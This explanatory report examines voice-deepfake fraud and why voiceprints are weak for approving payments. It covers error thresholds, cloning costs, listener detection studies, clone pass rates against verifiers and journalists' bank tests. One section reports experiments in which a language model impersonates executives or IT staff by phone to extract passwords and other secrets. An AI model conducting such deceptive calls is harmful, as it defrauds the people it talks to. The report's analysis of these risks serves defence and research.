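# Voice deepfakes in fraud, and the weakness of voice as a second factor for authorising transactions

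## How a voice is used to approve a payment

Synthetic speech is speech generated by software. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate synthetic speech that sounds like them, and a voice deepfake is cloned speech used to make others believe that person is speaking. Fraudsters adopted voice deepfakes because companies and banks already trusted voices when approving payments. When a director phones the accounts department or a customer phones the bank to request a transfer, the employee or automated system that takes the call relies partly on how the caller sounds.

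The frauds have three main targets. The first is company payment staff, who can release the largest sums. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reported that fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. The second is bank phone lines, because many verify customers by voice. The third is people who respond to emergencies, such as a parent who hears a child in trouble or a police call-taker who must send officers before anyone can check the story.

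### Something you know, have or are

A bank can check a customer's identity using three kinds of evidence, which security engineers call authentication factors: something the customer knows, such as a password or PIN; something they have, such as a phone, a card or a small device that generates codes; and something they are, meaning a trait of body or behaviour such as a fingerprint, face or voice. The kind of evidence doesn't depend on how the customer gives it. A customer can read out a one-time passcode over the phone just like a PIN, but *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, classes the passcode as something the customer has, because the digits come from a secret inside their device.

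A second factor is a further proof of identity, which must differ in kind from the first and should hold even when a thief has the first. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* gives the example of a PIN and a password, which together make one factor because the customer knows both. A fraudster who talks someone into revealing the password can probably get the PIN in the same conversation. To get a one-time passcode, the fraudster must get hold of the device or trick the customer again in the short time before the code expires. A voice used as a second factor is supposed to be something that a fraudster with all the customer's passwords still lacks.

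### Who is calling, and what they have agreed to

The World Bank's *About This Primer*, an introduction to biometrics for national identity systems, distinguishes identification, a one-to-many search to find out who someone is, from authentication, a one-to-one comparison to test a claim to be a particular person. HSBC's British phone line has used both. Software compares the caller's voice with the stored sample of the customer they claim to be and, according to HSBC UK (2020), also compares it in the background with a library of known fraudsters' voices. The World Bank's specialists rate voice as generally unreliable for one-to-many searches, so a match in that library is better treated as a reason to examine the call more closely than as proof of who is calling.

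Authorisation is the approval of one specific act, such as a payment of £8,000 to a given account. In NIST's model, authentication ends when the service opens a session for the customer. Confirming the customer's identity does not establish what they then want done.

A person can supply a good biometric sample without agreeing to anything. NIST gives the example of a phone's front camera, which may capture the owner's face while the owner is doing something unrelated, and therefore requires an explicit act, such as pressing a button, to show intent. A voice check that runs during ordinary conversation has the same problem, because a caller who asks about opening hours has already given the software enough speech to check.

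Some firms have treated account access and payment approval separately, at least for large sums. The US broker Charles Schwab told clients that its voice service would do away with PINs, but added in a disclosure that PINs "may still be required for higher-risk transactions" (*Introduction to voice ID service*, 2014). By contrast, the South African bank Absa introduced voiceprints so that private banking clients could carry out transactions through its call centre, according to Biometric Update's *Absa Bank deploys voice biometrics for phone banking transactions*.

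### Recognition by a person, matching by software

The older use of a voice as proof needs no equipment. A finance clerk picks up the phone, recognises the chief executive's voice and trusts it. Families routinely do the same. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who took a call from someone who sounded exactly like an acquaintance named Ajoy. The caller said that a relative was in a private hospital and needed money urgently. The man transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, then contacted the real Ajoy, who had made no such call. Nobody had asked the man to authenticate the caller, but he treated the familiar voice as both proof of identity and a reason to pay. People who judge a voice this way also weigh the story, the urgency and the number on the screen, and they do not know how often they are wrong.

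The newer use is speaker verification, in which software compares a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, a numerical summary made from samples of the customer's voice at enrolment. On later calls, the software makes a new summary and measures how similar the two are. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) traces this design through several generations of technology. Some phone lines ask for a set phrase, while others work on whatever the caller says.

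Banks bought this software largely to get rid of security questions. Fortune's *Meet your new password* (2013) named Barclays and the fund manager Vanguard as firms already using it with some customers, who no longer had to give a mother's maiden name. Nuance (2013), which supplied the Barclays system, reported that the bank liked the shorter calls, lower service costs and customer ratings, with 93% of customers scoring the service at nine or ten out of ten. These figures come from the vendor and reflect what it thought would sell. AP's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warns of AI voice fraud crisis in banking* (2025) reports that the method first became popular with wealthy clients, whom banks typically asked to speak a challenge phrase.

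The phrase that callers spoke soon became a slogan. Schwab's was "At Schwab my voice is my password", and HSBC's was similar. Opus Research's *HSBC rolling out voice and fingerprint based authentication to 15 million customers* (2016) reports more than 56 million enrolled voiceprints worldwide in November 2014, with financial firms accounting for 41% of installations. HSBC offered voice verification to its British customers in 2016. By early 2020 HSBC UK had over 2 million active users, about one customer in seven, and had verified callers by voice more than 25 million times.

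HSBC customers who enrolled in voice ID no longer had to recite letters from a telephone password or a PIN, according to Finextra's *HSBC to roll out voice and touch ID*, published at the launch. This replaced something the customer knows with something the customer is, so the number of factors stayed at one.

Phone lines of this kind are still spreading, although voice cloning has become easy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint for large transfers was "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*). A few months later, a US credit union announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that from the start of 2026 its members could use their voices instead of answering security questions or giving a password. Chase tells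 customers in *Security as unique as your voice* that they don't need to do anything, because the bank creates the voiceprint during their call.

### One transfer, from call to payment

Suppose a customer phones the bank to send £8,000 to a builder. Most of the checks in this example come from descriptions that banks and their suppliers have published.

The caller first claims an identity by keying in account details. This doesn't prove who is calling, because account numbers appear on invoices and in stolen data. HSBC UK blamed the doubling of fraudulent calls to its line in 2019 on data breaches at other companies, phishing emails and scam texts.

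Next the caller says the phrase, which is the first step that depends on their voice. Every customer says the same words, so the words are not secret, and the only test is how closely the voice matches the voiceprint. If the score is high enough, the caller gets access to the account.

An agent then takes the call. At Barclays Wealth, the software compared the caller's voice with the one on file at this stage, during 20 to 30 seconds of normal conversation, and silently signalled to the agent that the caller had passed. The agent also hears the caller, and has no reason to ask awkward questions if the voice fits the name and date of birth on the screen. The decision therefore depends on the voice a second time, through the agent's impression of it.

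When the caller asks for a transfer, the bank may apply a limit above which it can ask for further proof of identity. Barclays Wealth agents could fall back on security questions when a request exceeded a set level, and Schwab kept the PIN in reserve. Below the limit, the bank relies on the earlier voice match. It treats its belief that the caller is the account holder as sufficient ground for sending this sum to this payee, and checks nothing new at the step that matters most for the payment.

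HSBC's software keeps checking in the background that the person who began the call is still the one speaking. This helps if someone else takes over the phone, but the software does not check whether the payee is legitimate.

Finally, the agent reads back the name and the amount, the caller says yes, and the payment goes through. The "yes" is the authorisation, and only the sound of the caller's voice links it to the customer.

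Approval within a company takes fewer steps and depends even more on the voice. A caller who sounds like the chief executive phones a clerk and asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier. The clerk recognises the voice and takes it as proof that the chief executive is calling, has the power to order the payment, and means it. The clerk then logs in to the company's bank with a genuine password and code. If the caller is a fraudster, the bank's checks still pass, because the clerk is entitled to make the payment.

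FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* describes a service announced by Santander's British arm in which the customer calls from a unique number and repeats a short phrase. In principle this combines two factors, something you have (the phone) and something you are (the voice). How much security the number adds depends on how the bank checks it, because callers can fake the number that is displayed, which is known as caller-ID spoofing.

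### Two errors and one threshold

Voice-matching software sometimes accepts impostors and sometimes rejects real customers. *DRN 6199715*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, describes a mild case of the second error. In April 2025, Santander's voice recognition system failed to recognise a customer whose voice it had accepted in March. The bank's technical team thought background noise or crackling on the line might be the cause. The adviser got permission to make a £300 transfer anyway, and later that month Santander removed the voice check from the account so that the customer could use telephone banking again.

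Errors like this are inherent in the method because two samples of one person's voice are never identical. The software cannot require an exact match, as it would with a password, so it calculates a similarity score and accepts every caller who scores above a chosen threshold. The false match rate is the share of impostor attempts it accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of genuine attempts it rejects. If the technical team was right, the Santander customer's failed call was a false non-match.

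In a hypothetical example, a bank tests its voice verification system on 1,000 calls from real customers and 100,000 calls from impostors. The system scores each call from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Genuine callers rejected | False non-match rate | Impostors accepted | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 500 of 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 60 | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 10 of 100,000 | 0.01% |
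| 70 | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | 1 of 100,000 | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software or a clearer phone line can reduce both errors at once, but the bank still has to choose where to set the threshold. NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, by the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara, describes the same choice for a phone's fingerprint lock, where too low a setting lets anyone in and too high a setting shuts out the owner.

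Security staff usually prefer a low false match rate, because a rejected customer can try again or prove their identity another way. NIST does not permit voice as a biometric. For those it does permit, it requires no more than one false match in 10,000 and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. The rates in the middle row of the table would satisfy both.

HSBC UK counted 8.75 million voice verifications in 2019, and a 4% rejection rate on that many calls would turn away about 350,000 of them. Nuance reported a similar rate for Barclays, where the system verified 95% of enrolled customers on their first use and one in twenty failed. Colds and bad lines add to these failures. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* tells clients that a cold affects only a few of the hundreds of characteristics it checks, while the World Bank's specialists consider regular updates of the stored sample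 generally necessary because illness, surroundings and time all change a voice.

Every bank that uses voice checks needs another way to verify customers who fail them. Barclays Wealth and Schwab used the old security questions. A fraudster who knows the answers can fail the voice check on purpose and be asked the questions instead. Against that fraudster, the voiceprint protects the account no better than the questions it replaced.

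The low false match rate explains much of the confidence that banks placed in the method, but testers measure it using callers who make no effort to sound like the customer, which NIST calls a "zero-effort impostor attempt". HSBC UK identified more than 17,000 fraudulent calls in 2019. If all those callers had spoken in their own voices to a system with a false match rate of one in 10,000, only one or two would have got through. The rate cannot be used to predict how often a caller with a clone of the customer's voice will succeed.

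## How a voice is cloned, and whether listeners can tell

To make a voice deepfake, software turns a recording of the person being imitated into a numerical summary of how they sound, then generates new speech from that summary. The victim hears the result over a phone line.

### From a recording to a phone call

Most people have already made recordings that a fraudster could use to clone their voice. Executives give interviews and talks, and *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, lists social media videos and voice messages as sources for everyone else. A fraudster can also phone the target and record the answers. Ramsey's *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports that Britain's National Trading Standards has linked cold calls posing as a "lifestyle survey" to cloned voices and unauthorised direct debits.

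An encoder program reduces a recording of the target's voice to a list of numbers that describe the speaker. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) lists tone, accent, cadence, inflection and breathing patterns among the features that cloning software captures. A second program, the decoder, applies those features to words the target never spoke. The encoder's output resembles the voiceprint a bank keeps on file, since both keep what stays constant about a speaker and discard the words. A clone that reproduces the encoded features is therefore likely to score well against the voiceprint.

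Some cloning systems can imitate a voice from a short sample with no further training. Others train further on the target's speech for minutes or hours, which requires more recordings but can pick up more of the person's speaking habits.

The decoder can take its words from text or from speech. In text-to-speech, someone types a sentence and the software reads it out in the target's voice. In voice conversion, someone speaks the sentence and the software makes it sound like the target, keeping the words and most of the timing.

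Text-to-speech is enough for a voicemail, but in a conversation it leaves an awkward gap while the fraudster types each reply. Live voice conversion avoids this gap by processing the fraudster's speech in short slices as it arrives. A clerk who asks why a payment is so urgent gets an immediate answer, with the fraudster's own pauses and irritation. The fraudster still has to know what the target would know, but can change the story when the clerk hesitates. North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes a warning from the security firm Mandiant that automated defences are much less effective against such live attacks than against phishing emails.

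Phone calls can hide flaws in a cloned voice. A traditional call carries sound between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz and samples it 8,000 times a second, compared with 44,100 for ordinary digital audio. Much of the hiss of an "s", the breath between phrases and the faint metallic edge of some synthetic speech lies above that range, and compression blurs part of the rest. Newer "HD" calls carry a wider range, but only if both phones and every network between them support it. A victim who does notice something odd can easily blame a bad line, since those distort familiar voices too.

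### How much speech a clone needs

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, compared the requirements of six cloning systems.

| System | Method | Speech from the target | Time or cost per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS (open source) | Text-to-speech | 0.5–2 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Bert-VITS2 (open source) | Text-to-speech | 1–5 minutes | about 2 hours |
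| ElevenLabs (commercial) | Text-to-speech | 2–30 minutes | about $0.73 |
| Doubao (commercial) | Text-to-speech | 0.5–2 minutes | about $15 |
| Aliyun (commercial) | Text-to-speech | 20–30 minutes | about $645 |
| RVC (open source) | Voice conversion | 10–30 minutes | about 2 hours |

The most expensive service costs almost 900 times as much as the cheapest, but even its price is small compared with a fraudulent company payment. A fraudster can also hire someone else to do the work. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant behind the calls had paid a magician $150 to make the audio.

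A widely circulated figure for the audio needed to clone a voice is three seconds, much less than any figure in the table. Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* attributes to McAfee, which sells security software, the finding that three seconds of audio let a criminal clone a voice with "85% accuracy". Xavier describes it as an experiment in which three seconds gave an 85% "voice match". Neither wording means that 85% of listeners believed the clone or that it passed 85% of voice checks. A match score also means little without its scale. On the scale that Hong and colleagues used, where 1 is a perfect match, two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. A clone that scored 0.85 on that scale would resemble the speaker more closely than the speaker's own recordings usually resemble each other.

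There is better evidence that a few seconds of speech can produce a recognisable clone. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people, using only each person's responses to two prompts. The clips in their experiment averaged 5.4 seconds, so most of the samples used for cloning were probably well under a minute long. Listeners usually thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person.

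Fooling voice-authentication software may take more recorded speech than fooling a listener. Hong and colleagues warn that 10 to 30 minutes is enough, but the clones that often got past their verification software were each trained on 20 minutes. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a clone made from half a minute of speech, let alone three seconds, would do as well. The amount needed may matter a good deal to a bank customer whose only public speech is a holiday video, though it matters little for a chief executive with hours of talks online.

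### The number on the screen

A familiar voice is easier to believe when the call shows a familiar number. The caller's phone system sends the number that appears on the display. Engineers designed the network when a few carriers trusted one another, and for decades each carrier passed the number on without checking it. Businesses have good reasons to set the number themselves. A call centre, for example, may want every call to show its main line. Caller-ID spoofing uses the same freedom to show a false number, such as that of the victim's bank or daughter.

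*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) describes a rare test of number spoofing on people who did not know they were taking part in research. The researchers made ten versions of a fake scam call to 3,000 members of a university during one working week. A spoofed number significantly increased the share who gave away their social security numbers, and none of the calls needed a cloned voice.

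The main technical answer to caller ID spoofing is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which US regulators have required large carriers to use since 2021. The carrier where the call begins attaches a digital signature, and the carrier that delivers the call checks it. The signature includes one of three grades. An A means the carrier knows the customer and confirms their right to the number. A B means it knows the customer but cannot confirm their right to the number. A C means only that the carrier knows where the call entered its network, which is often all it can establish about a call from abroad.

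Signing has gaps that fraudsters can exploit. The signature travels over internet-based phone links, and older equipment along the route drops it. Many countries do not sign calls, and calls with a poor grade or no signature often ring anyway. Calls through messaging apps are outside the system, so a fraudster can impersonate someone there with a profile photograph and a name instead of a spoofed number. A fraudster who has taken over an executive's phone account can place a call that correctly receives an A grade.

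Call signing makes it harder to pose as a known number, but even a perfect signature verifies the number and cannot identify the person speaking. If a fraudster legitimately rents a number and then imitates the finance director, the call can still carry the top grade, so a clerk who takes a "verified" mark as proof of who is calling is mistaken.

### Calls that software handles alone

Voice conversion still needs a fraudster to speak on every call. Researchers have tested whether a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can hold the conversation instead.

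Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built an automated caller from commercial services. One program transcribed what the person on the line said, a language model composed a reply, and a speech service read it out. The caller used a stock voice, so the experiment tested conversation and persuasion without impersonating a known speaker.

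The 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and had a sheet of company information, some of it confidential. Each took three calls, in random order. Two were harmless, such as one from a courier asking about a delivery. In the third, the software posed as a partner firm's chief executive, an IT specialist or a personnel officer, and tried to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. Nobody told the participants that the callers were machines until afterwards.

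The software got the secret information from 124 of the 240 participants, or 52%. The participants were divided into four groups of 60, each given a stronger warning than the one before. In the group told only to behave professionally, 46 of 60 disclosed the information, or 77%. The last group was told that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company and that participants were responsible for protecting its information, and 20 of 60 still disclosed it.

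Some participants protected the company without deciding whether the caller was honest. Of the 116 who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking the caller to email the company's general address, and the software then hung up. Attacks also succeeded slightly less often in longer calls. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that more time gives people more chance to notice a fraud, but repeated refusals could instead be what makes the calls longer.

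The invented setting could have raised or lowered the rates. Volunteers lost nothing by revealing a made-up password, and may have thought it their job to be helpful, but they also had no frightened relative or angry boss to deal with. The fall from 77% to 33% is firmer evidence than either rate alone, because all four groups shared the same setting. The experiment had no human callers, so it cannot show whether software persuades better or worse than people do.

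Newer voice models have since allowed that comparison. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, produced with leading voice models or by human speakers. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants would or might have complied, rising to 36% for the scam involving a relative in distress. Listeners rated some of the synthetic voices about as persuasive as the human ones, and how persuasive a caller sounded predicted compliance better than any other factor.

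These rates are not comparable with those of Figueiredo and colleagues, because Heiding's participants judged a call without taking part in one, and the count includes people who only might have complied. People may be more or less likely to comply with a real call than they predict when judging someone else's.

The cost of scam calls may matter more than how persuasive they are. Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that one successful automated call costs between $0.50 and $1.16. Heiding and colleagues calculate that scam calls lose money if the caller earns a US wage, but that automated calls are profitable with several of the models. Scam call centres often operate where wages are much lower, so an existing gang would probably save less than that comparison suggests. Even so, software lets a gang hold many conversations at once, so a low success rate matters less.

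### Whether listeners can tell

Someone answering the phone may wonder whether the voice belongs to the person the caller claims to be, or whether it is human at all. These two judgements are easy to confuse. Barrington and colleagues tested them separately, on different groups.

In the identity experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips in which the speakers said different things, and decided whether one person had spoken both. Nobody told them that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the typical listener answered "same" every time. When they were genuine recordings of two people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" 11% of the time. When one clip was a clone of the other clip's speaker, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time, and the average was around 80%. Most clones therefore preserved the features listeners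 use to tell people apart.

The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. These rates are nearly useless in practice. A clerk with this level of skill who took 1,000 genuine calls from directors and ten from fraudsters using clones would catch about six of the clones, but would also wrongly suspect about 326 of the genuine calls. After a few weeks of such false alarms, most people would stop acting on their suspicions.

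British listeners did worse with clones made from more speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, cloned 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each and played single sentences to 50 people. The listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real speakers human 62% of the time. Psychologists measure such a difference with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

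d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of fakes called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the listener cannot tell the two apart. For 62% and 58%, d′ is 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1.

Stock voices, which imitate nobody in particular, were much easier to spot. Another 50 listeners called them human only 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the real speakers. Both experiments used the same recordings of real people, but listeners called them human far less often when the fakes were more convincing. When Lavan and colleagues mixed all three kinds in a further experiment, listeners called 70% of the clones human, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the stock voices.

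Lavan's team regenerated synthetic sentences that had audible faults and cut breaths and clicks from all the recordings, including the real ones. This removed clues that a voice was real as well as clues that it was fake, so the near-tie probably slightly overstates how convincing raw clones would be. But a fraudster who prepares a message in advance can also discard bad takes.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played Lavan's clips to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could hear each one only once. They got 54% right. On a scale of one to five, their confidence averaged 3.83 when they were right and 3.74 when they were wrong, so a clerk who feels sure about a voice has little reason to trust that feeling.

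A larger experiment suggests that listeners are also losing trust in real speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with clips from 138 synthesis systems. Compared with a 2021 version of the game, accuracy on synthetic speech fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Players did worse on synthetic clips from commercial services, which a fraudster can easily use, and caught only 61.3% of them.

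The real recordings in the two games came from different collections, so part of the drop may be due to the clips rather than the players. But in Lavan's study, listeners found the same genuine voices less believable alongside good clones, which is an independent reason to expect such a drop.

Forensic voice examiners detect clones better than ordinary listeners do, but they still miss many. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who regularly compare voices for criminal cases. The examiners recognised 94% of the English sentences and 84% of the Czech ones as fake when a 2022 open-source system had cloned the voices from about three minutes of speech, but 65% and 63% when a 2024 commercial service had made the clones. On a score that combines missed fakes with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, they reached 0.79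 on the commercial English clones, against 0.48 for 82 ordinary listeners.

The two examiners erred in opposite directions, though the pooled figures do not show this. In Czech, their working language, one accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only four of the 16 generated by the commercial service. The other caught all 16 generated sentences but also rejected 11 of the 16 genuine ones. Unlike Ivory's listeners, neither made a mistake while feeling highly certain. Two people are too few to represent the profession, but their results show how a listener suspicious enough to catch every clone may also reject most genuine speech.

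One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual casework tools. The main result is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the same speaker than a different one. Genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four commercial clones scored 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner did not flag either as synthetic despite knowing that the set contained fakes. The method measures how closely two voices agree and does not test whether a human produced them. An accounts clerk who recognises the boss's voice relies on the same comparison, but without specialist tools and with much less time.

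The broadest average comes from a meta-analysis of 56 papers and 86,155 participants, summarised in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). It puts listeners' accuracy on audio deepfakes at 62%, with wide uncertainty because only eight of its estimates concerned audio. The meta-analysis also dates from 2024 and pools results from software of very different ages.

Accuracy was far lower in a small experiment by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026). *Can You Tell It's AI?* reports that 22 people heard 16 openings of scam calls, half human and half synthetic, and classified only 37.5% correctly. The synthetic voices were stock voices, which Lavan's listeners had usually caught, but Bhatti's team wrote "um", "uh" and pauses into every script, and listeners took these hesitations as signs of a human speaker. The low accuracy may be due as much to the human actors, who were reading scripted hesitations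 aloud. Most listeners called five of the eight human clips synthetic. The paper also reports a d′ of about zero, which fits poorly with an accuracy so far below half. The experiment is better evidence that hesitations don't show a speaker is human than it is for any particular error rate.

The evidence for advice about what to listen for is similarly weak. Ivory's listeners who cited breathing were slightly more accurate, which is odd because Lavan's team had removed the breaths from those clips. Among Barrington's listeners, the worst performers relied on breathing as much as on any other cue. People also often mentioned background noise, but it had no measurable effect on accuracy. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest asking an unknown caller open-ended questions. That seems sensible against a recording or text-to-speech,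 but it is less promising against live voice conversion, because a person is giving the unscripted answers.

Practice improves listeners' accuracy slightly. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, while those who had played more than 15 rounds were right 71% of the time. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. The game told players the right answer after every clip, but a payment clerk usually learns that a voice was fake only after the money has been sent. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a 2026 experiment, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not improve their judgements.

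Warnings may work better when they make people less confident that they can hear a fake. According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, telling people how realistic AI voices have become protects them better than traditional scam warnings. It could also make them doubt genuine callers more, and Müller and Choong already see that doubt growing. This is tolerable if a payment clerk who has doubts makes a check that gives a clear answer, but much less so if the clerk just listens carefully again.

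### Warned listeners and hurried victims

Nearly all of these listeners knew they might hear a fake. Ivory and colleagues point out that telling listeners this arouses suspicion, and that people outside a laboratory generally assume a voice is genuine until something makes them doubt it. People may therefore be substantially worse at detecting fakes in daily life. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise reports that prior information about possible fakes affects how well people recognise them.

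Barrington's identity experiment comes closer to a victim's position, because its listeners had no warning and only had to decide who was speaking. But they had no other task and no reason to hurry, whereas a parent who hears a crying child, or a clerk whose managing director wants a payment before the bank closes, is paying attention to the story. The caller also gives a name before the victim has judged who is speaking, so the victim compares the voice with one expected person, in a situation where a strained or muffled voice seems natural.

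Knowing the speaker might help a victim detect a clone. Most experiments used strangers' voices, and a mother knows her son's voice far better than Barrington's listeners knew the voices in two short clips. She could notice a wrong turn of phrase or a missing accent. Lavan and colleagues mention other work in which people's impressions of a clone of someone they knew depended on how closely it resembled the real voice, which suggests that family are more likely than strangers to notice a poor clone. Even so, a 67-year-old in Kolkata mistook a voice for that of his acquaintance Ajoy.

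Age is another gap in the evidence. The survey cites a 2022 game in which older players were more easily fooled and native speakers of the language did better. Müller and Choong found no meaningful effect of age or native language, but they analysed players aged 18 to 49, and Ivory's listeners were 30 or younger, so neither result is much reassurance about pensioners.

One study, *It Really Worked!*, combined most of the conditions in staged scam calls to 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. Each call used a clone of the familiar person's voice and appeared to come from a number the recipient trusted. A study this small can show what such a call is like for the recipient, but it cannot reliably measure how often people comply. To measure that, researchers would have to make the same calls to a few hundred people who did not know they were being tested, which would frighten many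 of them.

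## How banks' voice checks work, and how often clones pass them

A bank's matching software compares every voice with a stored record in the same way, so a caller's threats or urgency do not affect the result. But the software does not check for signs that might alert a careful clerk, such as an odd request or a story that keeps changing.

### From enrolment to decision

Developers first train the software on recordings of many speakers. In the modern systems that Kamel and colleagues describe, the voiceprint is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from any stretch of speech. During training, developers adjust the network until it produces similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for recordings of different people.

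Customers then enrol. According to Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID*, the customer phones, and the bank confirms their identity "in the usual way", asks for consent to record them, and creates the voiceprint. AIB's *What is Voice ID?* says that customers of the Irish bank repeat the phrase "My Voice is my Password". Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* says that Centrelink, which pays Australian welfare benefits, asks callers to say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times.

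Enrolment relies on the older checks that the voiceprint is meant to improve on. A fraudster who knew the answers to a customer's security questions could, in principle, enrol their own voice, and the software would then recognise the fraudster as the customer on every later call.

On each later call the software makes a new embedding and scores its similarity to the stored one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space:

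similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the stored embedding and b the new one, both lists of numbers. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when their directions are unrelated.

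Real embeddings usually contain a few hundred numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a customer's stored embedding is (3, 1, 2) and today's call gives (2, 1, 2). The top of the fraction is 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 and the lengths are 3.74 and 3, so the score is 11 ÷ (3.74 × 3), or 0.98. A stranger whose speech gives (1, 3, −1) scores 4 ÷ 12.4, or 0.32. With a threshold of 0.6, the software accepts the customer and rejects the stranger.

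Some systems also check that the caller said the right words. But these steps, like the forensic examiner's comparison, don't test whether a living person produced the sound, so better matching alone doesn't stop a clone.

### Clones against a matching system

Hong and colleagues measured how often clones clear the threshold. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women, in a public collection of recordings. Each system then produced 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person. The team set the verifier's threshold to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, which they describe as standard where regulation demands such strictness.

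| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Clones from even the least successful system passed at more than 4,000 times the false match rate. If all of HSBC UK's 17,000 fraudulent callers had used clones of this quality against a verifier like this one, about 7,300 to 14,000 would have passed, instead of the one or two expected at the false match rate.

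The RVC clones scored 0.558 on average, and slightly fewer than half passed. The GPT-SoVITS clones averaged 0.598, and slightly more than half passed. If the scores spread evenly around their averages, the threshold was roughly between those two figures. Genuine recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8, so a threshold high enough to stop most of the Bert-VITS2 clones would also reject many real customers.

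These rates come from a verifier that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, not from any bank's system. They used a well-known research design and VoxCeleb, a public collection of more than a million clips, though they write in their abstract that clones can easily bypass commercial speaker verification. A commercial supplier might train on telephone speech, add a separate detector for fakes, or choose a different threshold. The recordings also did not pass through a phone network, which might have blurred the features that make a clone resemble its target.

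A fraudster may also get more than one try. If a bank allowed three attempts and each had an independent 43.1% chance of success, about 82% of fraudsters would get through at least once. Attempts on the same customer are not independent, because some voices are probably harder to clone than others, so the true figure would be lower.

RVC, the only voice-conversion system in the test, did worst. That is mildly reassuring about live calls, because voice conversion suits a fraudster who has to answer questions. But when a bank's phone line asks for a fixed phrase, the fraudster needs only a recording, and both text-to-speech systems did better than RVC.

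### Tests on live phone lines

Journalists have tested banks' live voice checks, usually on their own accounts. The first such test, in 2017, needed no cloning. The BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's voice check, and his non-identical twin got into the account by imitating his voice, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. HSBC said it would look at making the system more sensitive.

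Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes a test at Lloyds Bank in February 2023. The reporter, Joseph Cox, recorded about five minutes of speech and cloned it with a free service, after finding that most others handled a British accent badly. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting an improved version. Cox also had to give a date of birth, which fraudsters can often find in stolen data. He then had access to the balance and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

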